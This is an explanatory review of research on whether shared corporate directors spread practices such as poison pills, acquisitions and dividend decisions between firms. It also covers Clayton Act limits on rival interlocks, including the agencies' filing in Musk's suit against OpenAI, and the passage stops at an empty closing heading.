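# Whether board interlocks transmit behavior: the corporate evidence and how far it applies to nonprofits and AI labs

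## What a board interlock is and how it could carry behavior

A board interlock is a tie between two organizations created when one person sits on both boards. The organizations are usually companies, but foundations, universities and charities share directors too. Interlocks have linked large American companies since the early 1900s and soon drew political attention. In 1914 Louis Brandeis, a lawyer who would soon join the Supreme Court, argued that a handful of bankers dominated the corporate economy through their seats on other companies' boards.

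Early writers mostly assumed that such a network mattered. By the late 1980s, according to Chu and Davis's *Who Killed the Inner Circle?* (2016), sociologists had begun to trace its effects on corporate behavior. A company may adopt a practice some months after another company with which it shares a director. This is transmission only if the second company adopted the practice because of the shared director, and most of the difficulty in this field lies in telling whether it would have done so anyway.

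### What boards decide and who sits on them

A company's shareholders elect its board of directors. The board hires and dismisses the chief executive, oversees the managers who run the business, and votes on the largest decisions. *Shared Directors, Shared Decisions* (Shi, 2025) studied eight actions that boards control directly: starting a dividend, ending one, raising or cutting one by at least 20 percent, announcing a buyback of the company's own shares, selling new shares, and splitting shares or merging them into fewer. These actions suit research because each has a date and leaves a public record. But much of what a company does never comes before the board. It is much less obvious how a shared director could influence engineers' choice of a testing procedure than a board's decision about a dividend.

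An inside director is one of the company's own top executives, and an outside director is anyone else. *Director Interlocks* (2010), a set of University of Oregon course notes, lists the usual outside directors: executives of other firms, retired executives, large shareholders, people with useful connections outside business, and "trophy" directors whom a company wants for their prestige. Outsiders hold most board seats. At the median interlocked firm in Shi's data, insiders hold about one seat in seven. Outside directors know less about the company than its managers do, and Shi suggests that they therefore rely more on what they have learned elsewhere, including on other boards.

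### Kinds of interlock

In a direct interlock, companies A and B share a director. In an indirect interlock, they have no director in common, but each shares one with a third company, C, so an idea could still travel from A to B through C. Two companies can share several directors, but more than 92 percent of the interlocked pairs that Shi identified shared exactly one.

The shared director's employer also matters. When an executive of A sits on B's board, the tie has a direction, because that person's career and pay depend on A. When the shared director works for neither company, the tie is neutral. The Oregon notes call these strong and weak ties, which is slightly confusing because network researchers also use "strong" for ties between people who are close. Pennings (1977), in *Interlocking Directorates*, a review of the early studies, treated direction as a separate property and complained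 that hardly anyone measured it. One team that did measure it credited 90 percent of an executive's tie to the company that employed him and 10 percent to the company whose board he had joined. Neutral ties are now the norm. In Shi's data, only about 8 percent of the seats held by interlocked directors came with a top executive post at the same company.

Pennings also distinguished simultaneous ties from successive ones, in which a person leaves one organization and then joins the board of another. He expected successive ties to matter less, because people who leave lose their standing and their contacts. His reasoning is persuasive if the director's job is to speak for the old organization, but less so if the tie works by passing on knowledge, which a director keeps after leaving.

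Some arrangements resemble interlocks but fall outside the definition. Alfred Lin, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, sits on the board of the delivery company DoorDash. Another Sequoia partner, Ravi Gupta, sits on the board of its rival Instacart, which DoorDash has agreed to buy for $17 billion. *The $17 billion DoorDash-Instacart deal puts a spotlight on a16z* (Garfinkle, 2026) calls this an "investor-level" interlock. No single person sits on both boards, so DoorDash and Instacart have no direct interlock through Lin and Gupta. Their connection is closer to an indirect tie, with Sequoia as company C.

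Ties between companies are usually a by-product of choosing directors who hold other board seats. The few people who hold many seats account for a great many ties. A director who sits on *n* boards creates *n*(*n* − 1)/2 ties, so two seats make one tie, three make three, and nine make 36. The lawyer Vernon Jordan held nine seats for much of the 1980s and 1990s, according to Chu and Davis.

### How common interlocks are

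Shi matched a database of directors to the accounts of 9,053 publicly traded US firms, from the first quarter of 1994 to the third quarter of 2023. At some point, 7,151 of these firms (79 percent) shared a director with another firm in the sample. Ties lapse, so the share at any one time is lower. Counting each firm once per quarter, 57.8 percent of these firm-quarters had an interlock. The median tie lasted ten quarters. All the ties came from the roughly 18 percent of the 87,789 directors who ever served on two of the boards at once.

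The figure is higher among larger companies. In the early 2010s, nearly 85 percent of the firms in the S&P 1500, a stock index of large, medium and small companies, shared a director with another firm in the index, according to *Interlocking Directorates, Competition, and Innovation*.

Whether interlocks are becoming more or less common depends on the measure. Shi finds that the share of directors with more than one seat rose gradually from about 10 to 15 percent over the period. Chu and Davis, who counted ties in the S&P 1500, found that the average per company fell steeply, from 7.14 in 2000 to 4.98 in 2010. The samples differ, but both trends can also occur in the same sample. In 2000, 17 people each sat on six or more of the index's boards, and by 2010 nobody did. A director with two seats links one pair of companies, while a director with six links 15 pairs, so losing a few such people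 removes more ties than many new two-seat directors add. The network described in the classic studies of the 1980s and 1990s was therefore denser than the one in 2010, and a company in it was more likely to have several ties to firms that had already adopted a practice.

### Three ways a tie could carry behavior

Shi uses as a benchmark the case where directors rely only on public information and each board judges its own company's situation independently. In that case, one firm's dividend should make no difference to another firm just because they share a director. For transmission to occur, the shared director has to bring the board something it would otherwise lack.

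An interlock could carry behavior by passing private information between boards. Boards meet face to face, often for a whole day every month or two, and a shared director could learn things at one company that are useful to the other, such as what worried the finance chief, which advisers were good, and how large shareholders reacted in private. Shi's example is Bill Campbell, a Silicon Valley executive who sat on the boards of both Apple and the software company Intuit. Intuit paid its first cash dividend in late 2011, and a few quarters later Apple brought back dividends after 17 years without them. Intuit's dividend was public news, but only someone in Campbell's position could tell Apple's directors how Intuit's board had reached the decision. It is unknown whether he did, and Apple, which had a new chief executive and a very large amount of cash, might well have resumed dividends without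 him.

A director can also persuade a board without bringing new information. Someone who has voted for a policy at one company, and has come to regard it as what well-run companies do, will tend to argue for it at the next. Over time, people who keep meeting may come to hold the same views. The sociologist Michael Useem called the small group of executives and directors who sat on many boards the "inner circle", and found that they had a distinctive outlook on business and public affairs. Chu and Davis cite a related finding that companies whose executives served together on the same bank boards tended to donate to similar political candidates. Shared norms are a more likely explanation for this than confidential information, although companies with similar political interests might also send their executives to the same banks.

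The remaining channel is representation, in which the shared director looks after another organization's interests. Pennings's standard case is a bank officer on the board of a company that depends on the bank's loans. The officer may press the company to borrow less or keep more cash, and if the bank has officers on several such boards, the companies may come to resemble each other without imitating each other. Pennings called it co-optation when the company invites the banker in to win the goodwill of a powerful outsider, and coercion when the bank demands the seat to watch over its money. He conceded that an observer outside the companies often cannot tell which has happened.

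The case that interlocks usually exist for representation, to give one firm a voice on another's board, is fairly weak. Pennings found only faint and inconsistent links between a company's dependence on outside finance and its interlocks. When a tie is broken because a shared director dies or retires, the firms in most cases do not restore it, at least not right away, according to the Oregon notes. They would presumably hurry to do so if the tie were there for representation, so most ties seem to serve no purpose particular to that pair of firms. Representation may still matter a good deal where a director answers to an employer or an investment fund.

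Information and persuasion can run either way along a tie, and a neutral director can supply both. But representation should run mainly from the organization the director serves to the one whose board he or she has joined. Outsiders rarely see what directors say to each other, so researchers mostly have to infer which of these channels is at work from the kind of director and the direction in which a practice moves.

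### Two rival explanations

Interlocked companies can behave alike without any transmission between them. One reason is selection, in which companies that are already alike choose the same directors but would have behaved alike anyway. Another is a common shock, an outside event that affects interlocked companies at the same time. In late 2012, for example, many American firms moved their January dividends forward to December because they expected dividend taxes to rise in the new year.

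Anecdotes cannot separate these explanations from transmission. Shi notes that Byron Mallott, a former lieutenant governor of Alaska (the paper calls him its governor), sat on the boards of Alaska Communications Systems and Alaska Air Group when both sold new shares in 2005. Mallott may have carried the idea from one board to the other. But 2005 may equally have been a good year to sell shares, or the two companies may have wanted the same kind of director for the same reasons that they wanted capital. Shi does find transmission for some of the eight actions, but needed a much more elaborate design to find it.

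### The ban on sharing directors with a competitor

American law limits which interlocks exist for researchers to study. Section 8 of the Clayton Act, a 1914 antitrust statute, forbids anyone from serving as a director or officer of two competing corporations at the same time. The U.S. Code's *Interlocking directorates and officers* (2024) treats two corporations as competitors if an agreement between them to stop competing would break the antitrust laws. The rule exempts banks and small firms. For 2026, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the section with the Department of Justice, set the main size threshold at $54,402,000 in capital, surplus and undivided profits. Further exceptions cover companies whose competing sales are very small.

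Where the ban applies, a court needs no proof that the interlock did any harm, because the ban is meant to remove the opportunity for collusion before anyone uses it. The two agencies set out this reading in the *Statement of Interest of the United States and Federal Trade Commission* (2025), which they filed in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and others. Musk's complaint alleged that Reid Hoffman sat on the boards of both OpenAI and Microsoft from 2017 to 2023, and that a Microsoft vice president, Deannah Templeton, later joined OpenAI's board as a non-voting member. The agencies took no position on those facts, but argued that a resignation does not by itself end a claim under Section 8, and that a company cannot escape the rule by giving its agent on a rival's board a title other than director.

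Compliance with this strict rule is patchy. Miles, Lemley and Van Loo (2025), in *Anticompetitive Directors*, used a database in which investment funds classify companies by their actual competitors. They found that 8.1 percent of companies with at least five known directors shared a director with a direct competitor. Garfinkle puts the total at 1,777 cases involving 2,309 companies. About 65 percent of the directors involved were leaders of private equity, venture capital or other funds that had invested in the companies, and it is easiest to believe that a director represents a fund in such cases. The legal status of investor-level interlocks is less settled. The Department of Justice is reportedly investigating the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz over partners who sit on the boards of two rival data companies, Databricks and Fivetran.

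Because of Section 8, most samples in interlock research contain few direct rivals. Shi relies on the law to exclude them and applies no filter of his own, so some illegal ties may remain in his data. His data also include companies in related businesses. About a third of his interlocked pairs belong to the same broad industry, and 11 percent share the same narrow industry code. Still, the two firms in a typical pair do not compete for customers, and a shared director has little reason to keep one firm's experience from the other. A director shared by rivals, however, owes loyalty to both and might hold back what one of them has learned, or might encourage both to compete less hard.

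## Adoption histories: how the poison pill spread

An adoption history records when, if ever, each firm in a group adopted a practice. Researchers can combine it with lists of directors to check whether firms that share a director with an earlier adopter take up the practice sooner than other firms. In the best-known study of this kind, *Agents without Principles?* (1991), the sociologist Gerald Davis traced the spread of the poison pill, a takeover defense, through the boards of the largest American companies in the second half of the 1980s.

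### How a poison pill works

In a hostile takeover, a bidder tries to buy a company against its board's wishes, usually by offering shareholders more than the market price. A poison pill makes this ruinously expensive. The board gives every shareholder a right that takes effect if someone acquires more than a certain stake, often 15 or 20 percent of the company. Everyone except that buyer may then purchase new shares at a large discount.

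Suppose a company has 100 million shares worth $50 each, and a bidder acquires 20 million of them. The pill lets the other shareholders buy one new share at $25 for each of the 80 million they hold. If they all do so, the company has 180 million shares and an extra $2 billion in cash. The bidder's stake shrinks from 20 to 11 percent of the company, and its value falls from $1 billion to about $780 million. The other shareholders gain what the bidder loses. Bidders almost never let this happen, so they have to win over the board or replace it. *Shadow Pills, Visible Pill Policy, and Firm Value* (2026) describes the pill as, in effect, a board veto over any hostile acquisition.

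The pill first appeared in late 1982. *The Effects of Poison Pills on the Wealth of Target Shareholders* (1986), a study by economists at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator, described it as the most popular and controversial defense against hostile takeovers. Pills are controversial because managers can use them to protect their own jobs, although boards can also use them to hold out for a better price. Economists still disagree about which use is more common. Several recent studies link pills to lower company values, but firms that adopt pills also differ in other ways from firms that don't.

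The pill is well suited to research on interlocks because a board can adopt one at a single meeting without asking the shareholders, and the adoption has a public date. Adopting one before a bid is rather puzzling, though, because a board that can adopt a pill within days of a bid already has what *Shadow Pills, Visible Pill Policy, and Firm Value* calls a "shadow" pill. Adopting early therefore adds little legal protection, at least once the courts have accepted the device. The decision may then depend a good deal on whether directors think a respectable company should have a pill, and a director who had already voted for one elsewhere could plausibly sway a board on that question.

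### Davis's model

Davis followed the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, from July 1984 to August 1989. His data consist of 5,859 firm-quarters, each covering one firm for three months. A firm leaves the data once it adopts a pill.

He analyzed them with a Cox model, a method that medical researchers use to study how long patients survive. Here the event is adoption instead of death. The model describes each firm's adoption rate, or hazard, which is the chance that a firm without a pill will adopt one in the next quarter. Chu and Davis, who later reused Davis's estimates in a simulation, give the part of the model that concerns the network:

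adoption rate = *h*₀(*t*) × exp[0.2094 ln(*I* + 1) + 0.643 ln(*A* + 1) − 0.1689 *Q*]

The first term, *h*₀(*t*), is the baseline rate in quarter *t*. It can vary in any way from quarter to quarter, but it is the same for every firm. The exponential multiplies the baseline to adjust it for each firm, and it equals 1 for a firm with no interlocks.

*I* is the number of other boards with which the firm shares a director. Its positive coefficient means that firms with more of these ties tended to adopt sooner, even if none of the ties were to adopters. A firm with seven such ties would adopt at about 1.5 times the baseline rate.

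*A* is the number of those boards that adopted a pill in an earlier quarter. The time lag rules out cases in which two boards acted together. The logarithm makes each additional tie count for less than the one before, since ln(*A* + 1) rises by 0.69 when a firm goes from no ties to one, but by only 0.15 from five to six.

*Q* is a squared term that allows the effect of further ties to level off or reverse. Chu and Davis print it as ln(*A*² + 1), but with that formula the adoption rate would keep rising with each additional tie, and they report that it peaked at six. Davis probably used the square of ln(*A* + 1), which puts the peak between five and six ties. The choice of formula makes little difference for firms with only one or two ties.

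Davis estimated the coefficients by comparing each adopter with all the firms that could have adopted in the same quarter. Suppose three firms have no pill, one of them has a tie to an adopter, and the tie multiplies its adoption rate by 1.61. If exactly one of the three adopts, the chance that it is the tied firm is 1.61/(1.61 + 1 + 1), or 45 percent, compared with 33 percent if the tie made no difference. The estimates are the coefficients that make the actual sequence of adopters most likely. The baseline rate cancels out of the fraction, so Davis did not have to explain why pills were more popular in some quarters than in others.

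### What Davis found

One tie to an adopter raised a firm's adoption rate by about 61 percent compared with having none. Two ties nearly doubled the rate, and six multiplied it by about 2.5. According to Chu and Davis, the number of these ties predicted adoption better than anything else in the study.

Adoption by other firms in the same industry had no detectable effect. This counts against two alternatives to transmission. If boards had merely read about other companies' pills in the newspapers, we would expect them to pay particular attention to their competitors. And if pills had followed waves of takeovers through one industry after another, firms in the same industry should have adopted them at similar times. Because the law mostly keeps competitors from sharing directors, the ties in Davis's data were largely between firms that did not compete, and the tied firms' adoptions moved together.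 The result does not rule out every outside threat as an explanation, because a corporate raider may look for companies with cheap shares or spare cash in any industry.

The pattern has conspicuous exceptions. AT&T, the telephone company, had 32 ties to adopters and never adopted a pill, perhaps because very few bidders could have raised the money to buy a company its size. AT&T may also help explain the supposed peak at six ties. With *Q* as the square of ln(*A* + 1), the equation gives a firm with 32 ties to adopters an adoption rate only about 20 percent higher than that of an equally connected firm with none. Hardly any firm had so many ties, so a single one that never adopted could do much to bend the curve downward. The peak is therefore weak evidence that a seventh or eighth tie makes a board less likely to copy the firms it is tied to.

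The 61 percent figure probably overstates what a tie to an adopter adds. The coefficients that Chu and Davis give imply that a firm with such a tie has an adoption rate about 40 percent higher than a firm with the same total number of interlocks but no tie to an adopter. They yield 61 percent only if the second firm has no interlocks at all, so part of that difference comes from being connected to anyone. (At six ties, the same calculation gives a multiple of roughly 2.8 instead of the published 2.5, so Davis may have taken his multiples from a different version of the model.) The 40 percent figure is the better guide to transmission because it compares firms that differ in what their neighbors have done, not in how many neighbors they have.

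### What the effect means for a single firm

The practical effect of a 61 percent increase in the adoption rate depends on the baseline. If a firm with no ties to adopters had an 8 percent chance of adopting each quarter, for example, its chance of adopting within a year would be 28 percent (1 − 0.92⁴). One tie to an adopter would raise the quarterly chance to 12.9 percent and the yearly chance to 42 percent. With the more cautious estimate of a 40 percent increase, the quarterly chance would be 11.2 percent and the yearly chance 38 percent.

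So even if transmission explains the whole difference, two-thirds of the tied firms that adopt within the year would have done so without the tie. The shared director brings some adoptions forward and causes others that would never have happened, but for any single adopter with a single tie, the tie was probably not decisive.

A baseline of 8 percent a quarter is also fairly high for the period. In the simulation that Chu and Davis fitted to Davis's adoption data, 62 percent of all firms, tied and untied, adopted within 20 quarters. That is equivalent to just under 5 percent of the remaining firms adopting each quarter. With a baseline of 4 percent, 15 percent of untied firms and 23 percent of firms with one tie would adopt within a year.

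### The Household ruling

In the first quarters of Davis's study, nobody knew whether the pill was legal. Household International, a financial services company, had adopted one in August 1984, and John Moran, one of its directors, sued to have it struck down. In November 1985 the Supreme Court of Delaware, where about half of the largest American companies are incorporated, ruled for the company in *Moran v. Household International*. Anderson (2026) ranks the decision among the most important developments in corporate law.

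The ruling was public, so every board learned at the same time that a pill would probably stand up in court. Adoptions came fastest about a year later, around the tenth quarter of the period. A firm that adopted a pill in 1986, some months after a company that shared one of its directors, may simply have been slower to act on the ruling.

Davis's model deals with part of this problem. If the ruling tripled every firm's adoption rate, it tripled all the numbers in the fraction above, and the tied firm's chance of being the adopter stayed at 45 percent. The ruling therefore cannot produce a false network effect if it raised all firms' rates by the same proportion, but it could if it had a larger effect on firms with many ties to adopters. Such firms may have been quicker to take legal advice, or may have had the same advisers. A New York lawyer, Martin Lipton, had invented the pill, and corporate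 law firms recommended it to their clients. If two companies shared a law firm as well as a director, the lawyers could have brought the pill to both, and a model that includes only directors would wrongly attribute its spread to the shared director.

As the pill spread, it also became harder to separate the effect of a firm's ties to adopters from the effect of its ties in general. Once 60 percent of companies have a pill, a firm with ten interlocks will have about six ties to adopters, and a firm with 20 will have about 12. In the later periods of Davis's study, the correlation between the two counts was above 0.9. The equation includes both, but separating their effects depends on firms with many ties but few to adopters, and the data contain few such firms. At a correlation of 0.9, only 19 percent of the variation in ties to adopters is independent of total ties. In an ordinary regression,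 this would make the estimated effect about 2.3 times as uncertain as if the two were unrelated.

The quarters before the ruling are more informative. Equally connected firms then differed more in how many of their neighbors had a pill. Private knowledge was also more useful, because a director who had heard one board discuss the legal risks could tell another board something it could not find in a court report. But there were fewer adoptions to study in those quarters, and Davis's overall estimate combines those quarters with a later period when inside knowledge was less useful and the evidence was weaker.

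### Whether connected firms had more to fear

Well-connected firms may instead have adopted pills because they were likelier targets. Companies with many interlocks tend to be large and prominent, and if raiders preferred such companies, the boards of those companies would have wanted protection regardless of what their directors had seen elsewhere. In *Organization Theory and the Market for Corporate Control* (1992), Davis and Suzanne Stout examined what made large American companies likely to receive a takeover bid in the 1980s and found that network ties did not predict bids.

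That makes it less likely that the danger of a takeover explains the association between ties and pills. But it doesn't settle what directors believed, and boards act on the threat they perceive. A director who had just been through a bid at another company may well have overestimated the danger. If that director's alarm persuaded the second board to adopt a pill, the shared director would still have caused the adoption, by spreading the fear of a takeover as well as the pill.

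Selection remains a possible explanation, because neither Davis's model nor the study of takeover bids accounts for other similarities between firms, such as how much their managers dislike outside interference.

### A practice that did not follow the same ties

In *Corporate Elite Networks and Governance Changes in the 1980s* (1997), Davis and Henrich Greve compared the pill with another response to takeovers, the golden parachute, which is a contract that promises top executives a large payment if they lose their jobs because of a change of ownership. They found that pills spread rapidly from board to board through shared directors, while parachutes spread slowly and mainly among companies located near each other.

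The comparison is useful because similar companies adopted both practices in roughly the same years, in response to the same wave of takeovers. If interlocks only indicated that companies were alike in some general way, ties to earlier adopters should have predicted parachutes about as well as pills. Someone who doubts that directors spread the pill would have to explain what else interlocked companies shared that made them want pills, but not parachutes, at the same time. One possible answer is that they shared law firms, since lawyers helped promote the pill.

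Davis and Greve attributed the difference to what each kind of tie conveyed and to how legitimate the practices seemed to the people deciding on them. A pill could pass as a defense of the company, so a director could recommend it to another board in good conscience. A parachute more obviously benefited the executives, and companies seem to have followed what was acceptable locally. This interpretation of the two patterns is plausible, but they could not observe what directors told each other. Geographic proximity is also a vague channel, since executives in the same city may meet at clubs and charities, use the same pay consultants, and read the same newspaper.

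Whatever the reason, boards had to approve parachutes too. So a practice does not necessarily spread through interlocks just because directors vote on it.

### Reforms that limited chief executives

Pills and parachutes both suited incumbent managers, so the network may have mainly spread ideas that executives already liked. James Westphal and Edward Zajac studied the opposite kind of change in *Defections from the Inner Circle* (1997), looking at reforms that made boards more independent of the chief executive, such as appointing someone else as chair.

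Westphal and Zajac started from the idea of an unwritten bargain among chief executives. Many outside directors were themselves chief executives, and each could expect lenient treatment from his own board as long as chief executives in general were lenient on the boards where they served. Westphal and Zajac found that chief executives whose own boards had gained power over them tended to support similar changes at other companies. They no longer benefited from the bargain, so they had less reason to honor it.

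Here the practice moves from the company that employs the shared director to the one where he is an outsider. The explanation requires no private information, because everyone in business knew that the jobs of chair and chief executive could be separated. The change was in one director's willingness to press for it. A board that had already decided on reform might have recruited a chief executive with experience of it, in which case his arrival would be a result of the decision. But the study does show that interlocks didn't only spread practices that protected managers. What they spread seems to have depended on the shared director's recent experience.

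### Pills after the 1980s

To test how the thinner network of 2010 would affect the spread of a practice like the pill, Chu and Davis simulated 20 quarters of adoption on two networks, one of 593 large companies in 1982 and the other of the S&P 500 in 2010. They applied the adoption rates implied by Davis's equation to both networks and ran each simulation 1,000 times.

In the tenth quarter, two-thirds of the companies adopting on the 1982 network had ties to three or more earlier adopters, compared with only a quarter on the 2010 network. Chu and Davis concluded that a new practice could no longer spread rapidly through ties to several adopters, because the typical company would not have several such ties until the practice was already widespread.

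The simulation assumes that Davis's coefficients measure transmission, so it cannot be evidence that they do. Simulated adoption after five years fell only from 62 to 50 percent, even though companies in the 2010 network were much less exposed to earlier adopters. The baseline rate, which the simulation kept the same for both networks, accounted for a large part of the spread. If the equation is right, interlocks had more influence on which companies adopted first than on whether the pill became common.

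Ties to single adopters continued to predict pills. Johnson, Karpoff and Wittry (2019), in *The consequences to directors of deploying poison pills*, studied 18,600 directors at 3,441 American firms that adopted 470 new pills between 2003 and 2015. They mainly wanted to know how adopting a pill affected a director's career, so they needed measures that predicted adoption but had no other effect on the career. One was the number of a director's colleagues who also sat on the boards of pill-adopting firms in other industries. It predicted adoption strongly, well above the usual statistical standard for such a measure. The association that Davis found was therefore not limited to the 1980s or to the months after the Household ruling.

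A strong association still does not prove transmission, since directors who favor pills may end up on the same boards. The team's other measure was whether a director's colleagues had encountered new court decisions or state laws on pills through their other boards, and it also strongly predicted adoption. Shared preferences are a harder explanation to apply here, because the colleagues do not control when a court or legislature acts. However, a decision prominent enough to reach them might have reached the rest of the board by other routes.

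Directors' experience of adopting a pill had meanwhile changed, because shareholders had turned against the device. Johnson and colleagues found that for directors involved in their first pill, the average vote margin (the percentage of votes in favor minus the percentage against or withheld) fell from 75 percent three years before the adoption to 59 percent in the election right after it. The drop was 5.7 percentage points after adjusting for the firm's performance and for lasting differences between directors. These directors also became more likely to lose their seats and less likely to gain new ones. The effects were concentrated among directors of older companies.

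The penalty came almost entirely from the first pill, and a second or third did no statistically detectable further harm to the director's career. A shared director who had already adopted a pill therefore had less to lose from another than colleagues who had never adopted one. Instead of arguing against pills on other boards, as the first penalty might lead one to expect, the director could support them even without private information or particular enthusiasm for pills.

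## Acquisition studies: what is copied and when the tie matters

Buying another company is a bigger decision than adopting a poison pill, a standard legal device that a board either has or does not, and there is more about it to copy. A board could imitate how many companies another firm buys, what kind it buys, how much it pays, or how it decides. An acquisition also requires money and a suitable target, so a director's enthusiasm is less likely to be enough to make one happen.

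### Copying a partner's acquisitions

Haunschild (1993), in *Interorganizational Imitation*, studied acquisitions by 327 firms from 1981 to 1990. She argued that managers who sit on other companies' boards see those companies make acquisitions and follow their example. She therefore looked at the ties created by a firm's own executives, not those created by its outside directors. An executive who gets an idea from another board is also well placed to act on it.

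Haunschild found that firms imitated the acquisitions of their interlock partners, the firms they were tied to through directors. She also examined other explanations for the pattern and still concluded that firms were imitating their partners.

A later replication by Westphal, Seidel and Stewart, *Second-Order Imitation* (2001), gives an idea of the size of the effect. They studied 433 large American companies from 1990 to 1994. Like Haunschild, they counted acquisitions over two-year periods and separated related acquisitions, in which the buyer and the target belong to the same broad industry, from diversifying ones, but they also included outside directors' ties. For diversifying acquisitions, they estimated a coefficient of 0.051 on the change in partners' activity, with a standard error of 0.023. In their type of model, this means that a one-unit increase in that change was associated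 with about 5 percent more activity at the focal firm, the one whose behavior is being explained. The percentage is only a rough guide, because the model is meant for counts and the outcome was a change, which can be negative.

The effect looks small compared with the 40 percent difference for poison pills, although the two are measured in different units. A common shock could also explain it, since cheap credit or high share prices can encourage many companies to make acquisitions at once. Westphal and colleagues included a separate term for each year, which removes swings that affect all firms equally. But a shock that mainly affected well-connected firms could still look like imitation.

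Reuning-Elliot (1997), in *The Impact of Director Interlocks on Interorganizational Imitation in Germany*, examined 193 German firms from 1982 to 1989, nearly the same years as Haunschild's study. Unlike Haunschild, Reuning-Elliot found no significant evidence that firms imitated their interlock partners' acquisitions. The number of acquisitions a firm had already made did predict further acquisitions.

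Reuning-Elliot suggested that the difference might be due to German merger policy and cartel law, business culture, or co-determination, which gives employees seats on the boards of large companies. German companies also have a supervisory board separate from the executives who run the business, so a shared director may be further from the people planning an acquisition. These explanations are all plausible, but a comparison of two countries cannot show which of them matters. The sample was also smaller than Haunschild's, and a study of 193 firms could easily miss a true effect of only about 5 percent. The German result therefore does not prove that interlocks had no influence there, but it is a reason not to assume that the American findings apply elsewhere.

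### What firms pay

In her next study, in 1994, Haunschild examined the premium, the amount a buyer pays above the target's market price. Nobody knows beforehand what the right premium is. She expected interlock partners to have more influence when the target's value was uncertain, because managers would have less other information to guide them.

That prediction helps separate transmission from selection. If interlocked firms paid similar premiums only because their managers were equally extravagant, they should overpay whether or not the target is hard to value. Managers who use their partners' prices as information need them most when the target is hard to value.

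Partners' experience may also improve a firm's judgment. Beckman and Haunschild (2002), in *Network Learning*, studied acquisition premiums and acquirers' stock market performance from 1986 to 1997. They found that firms whose partners had more varied experience tended to pay less, and that their acquisitions performed better. Copying the average premium would not produce this difference, because partners who paid 20, 40 and 60 percent have the same average as partners who all paid 40 percent.

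Firms also paid less when their partners differed in size, had completed deals of different sizes, or had unique information. This looks more like learning than imitation, since a director who has seen several prices can ask why they differed. But well-run companies might both attract a more varied set of directors and bargain harder, in which case the lower prices would reflect the company's own skill rather than its partners' experience.

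### Other sources of information

If a shared director mainly contributes information, the tie should matter less to a firm that can get the same information elsewhere. Haunschild and Beckman (1998) tested this in *When do interlocks matter?* using three alternative sources of information. One was the chief executive's membership in the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies.

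In its simplest form, a test of this kind estimates an equation such as

acquisitions = *a* + *bP* + *cR* + *d*(*P* × *R*)

where *P* is the acquisition activity of a firm's partners, and *R* is 1 if its chief executive belongs to the Roundtable and 0 otherwise. The influence of partners is *b* for firms outside the Roundtable and *b* + *d* for members. If the Roundtable and the interlock supply the same information, *d* should be negative.

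Two of the three sources, including Roundtable membership, weakened the influence of interlocks, and the third strengthened it. Haunschild and Beckman concluded that some sources substitute for a shared director while others complement one. For example, a public report of a wave of acquisitions might make directors more eager to hear from someone who had been through an acquisition.

The two negative results are fairly good evidence for transmission, because it is not obvious why Roundtable membership should weaken a resemblance that came only from selection. They are weaker evidence that interlocks transmit information. Chief executives can pick up norms as well as facts at the Roundtable, so a tie that worked by persuasion might also matter less to Roundtable members. A theory that allows other sources to either weaken or strengthen the tie's effect is also hard to refute unless it specifies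 in advance which source will do which.

Haunschild and Beckman also found that similar partners had more influence than dissimilar ones. A director's experience is presumably more useful when it comes from a company in a comparable position. But selection would also produce this pattern.

### Which directors have more influence

Shi's study of eight corporate actions other than acquisitions gives more detail on which ties matter. Firms were less likely to follow a partner's action when the shared director was busy, and more likely to follow several of the actions when the director had long tenure. Boards dominated by outsiders also followed their partners more. Whether the director sat on the finance committee made little difference, which suggests that any influence works through the full board.

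The finding on busy directors affects how to interpret the decline of very well-connected directors. If a director with many seats has little attention to give each board, each of that director's ties may transmit less influence than a tie created by someone with two seats. Counting ties would then overstate how much influence the network lost as these directors disappeared.

Westphal and colleagues chose not to account for tenure because they expected directors, who attend frequent meetings, to learn fairly quickly how another board works. That is reasonable, but Shi's result suggests that learning is only part of the process. A director may understand a practice within a year but need much longer to gain the standing to persuade colleagues to adopt it.

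Shi also found that ties through top executives had weaker effects, which casts some doubt on Haunschild's decision to concentrate on them. Shi attributes this to executives already knowing a great deal about their own company and so relying less on what they hear elsewhere. Both findings may be right, because an executive who wants to buy companies can start looking for a target, while a dividend needs the agreement of a board on which outsiders usually have most of the votes. The studies also cover different periods, and outside directors may have had less say in the 1980s.

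Whether the companies compete also matters. In *Leaky Director Networks and Innovation Herding*, Cabezon and Hoberg (2026) found that technology spread most strongly where director networks densely connected competing firms, and where the law did less to deter directors from leaking information. A director shared by rivals may therefore pass secrets between them, and samples with few direct competitors may miss some of the strongest transmission.

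### Copying a way of deciding

Most interlocks connect companies in different industries, which limits what one can sensibly copy from another. A drug company has no reason to match a cosmetics company's research budget. But it could copy the way the cosmetics company sets its budget, for instance by matching what its own competitors spend. Westphal and colleagues call this second-order imitation, to distinguish it from first-order imitation, which is copying the policy itself.

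In one example, two interlocked firms each spend 4 percent of sales on research and development. The first firm's competitors spend 12 percent on average, and the second firm's competitors spend 1 percent. The first firm decides to match its industry and raises its spending by 8 percentage points. The second learns this approach from the first and cuts its spending by 3 points to match its own industry. The two firms' spending is now 11 points apart, so a study that looked only for similar spending would find no effect from the tie.

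Westphal and colleagues tested whether a firm became more like its competitors after its interlock partners had become more like theirs. They measured how closely each firm resembled the others in its industry in three areas: business strategy, acquisitions, and the share of the chief executive's pay that came from long-term incentives. For business strategy, they used five ratios, including advertising and research spending as shares of sales. They counted only the firm's own changes, so a firm that stayed the same while its competitors became more like it did not count as an imitator.

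Firms did follow their partners in this sense in all three areas, but the effects were small. Based on the published coefficients, when partners' similarity to their competitors was one standard deviation higher, the focal firm's similarity to its own competitors was higher by about 0.11 standard deviations for strategy, 0.12 for pay and 0.06 for acquisitions. Westphal and colleagues found no first-order imitation of strategy or pay in the same companies.

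The habit of following competitors also crossed from one policy area to another. For example, firms whose interlock partners had moved toward their competitors' pay policies tended to move toward their own competitors' acquisition activity. Five of the six possible links between areas were statistically significant; the exception was the link from partners' acquisitions to the focal firm's pay. This pattern is hard to explain if directors carry only particular policies. Selection explains it more easily, because companies that like to compare themselves with competitors in everything might choose directors from companies that do the same. Consultants who sell such comparisons could also have served both firms, and the analysis did not account for them.

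Westphal and colleagues then argued that Haunschild's original finding might reflect second-order imitation. When they added their measure of it to the replication, the coefficient on partners' acquisitions fell from 0.051 to 0.032 and was no longer significant. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the standard error also rose from 0.023 to 0.035, so even an unchanged coefficient of 0.051 would have missed the usual threshold. They also switched to a different type of model, which makes the two coefficients hard to compare. The data are compatible with firms copying both their partners' acquisitions and their partners' habit of watching competitors.

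### What the survey adds

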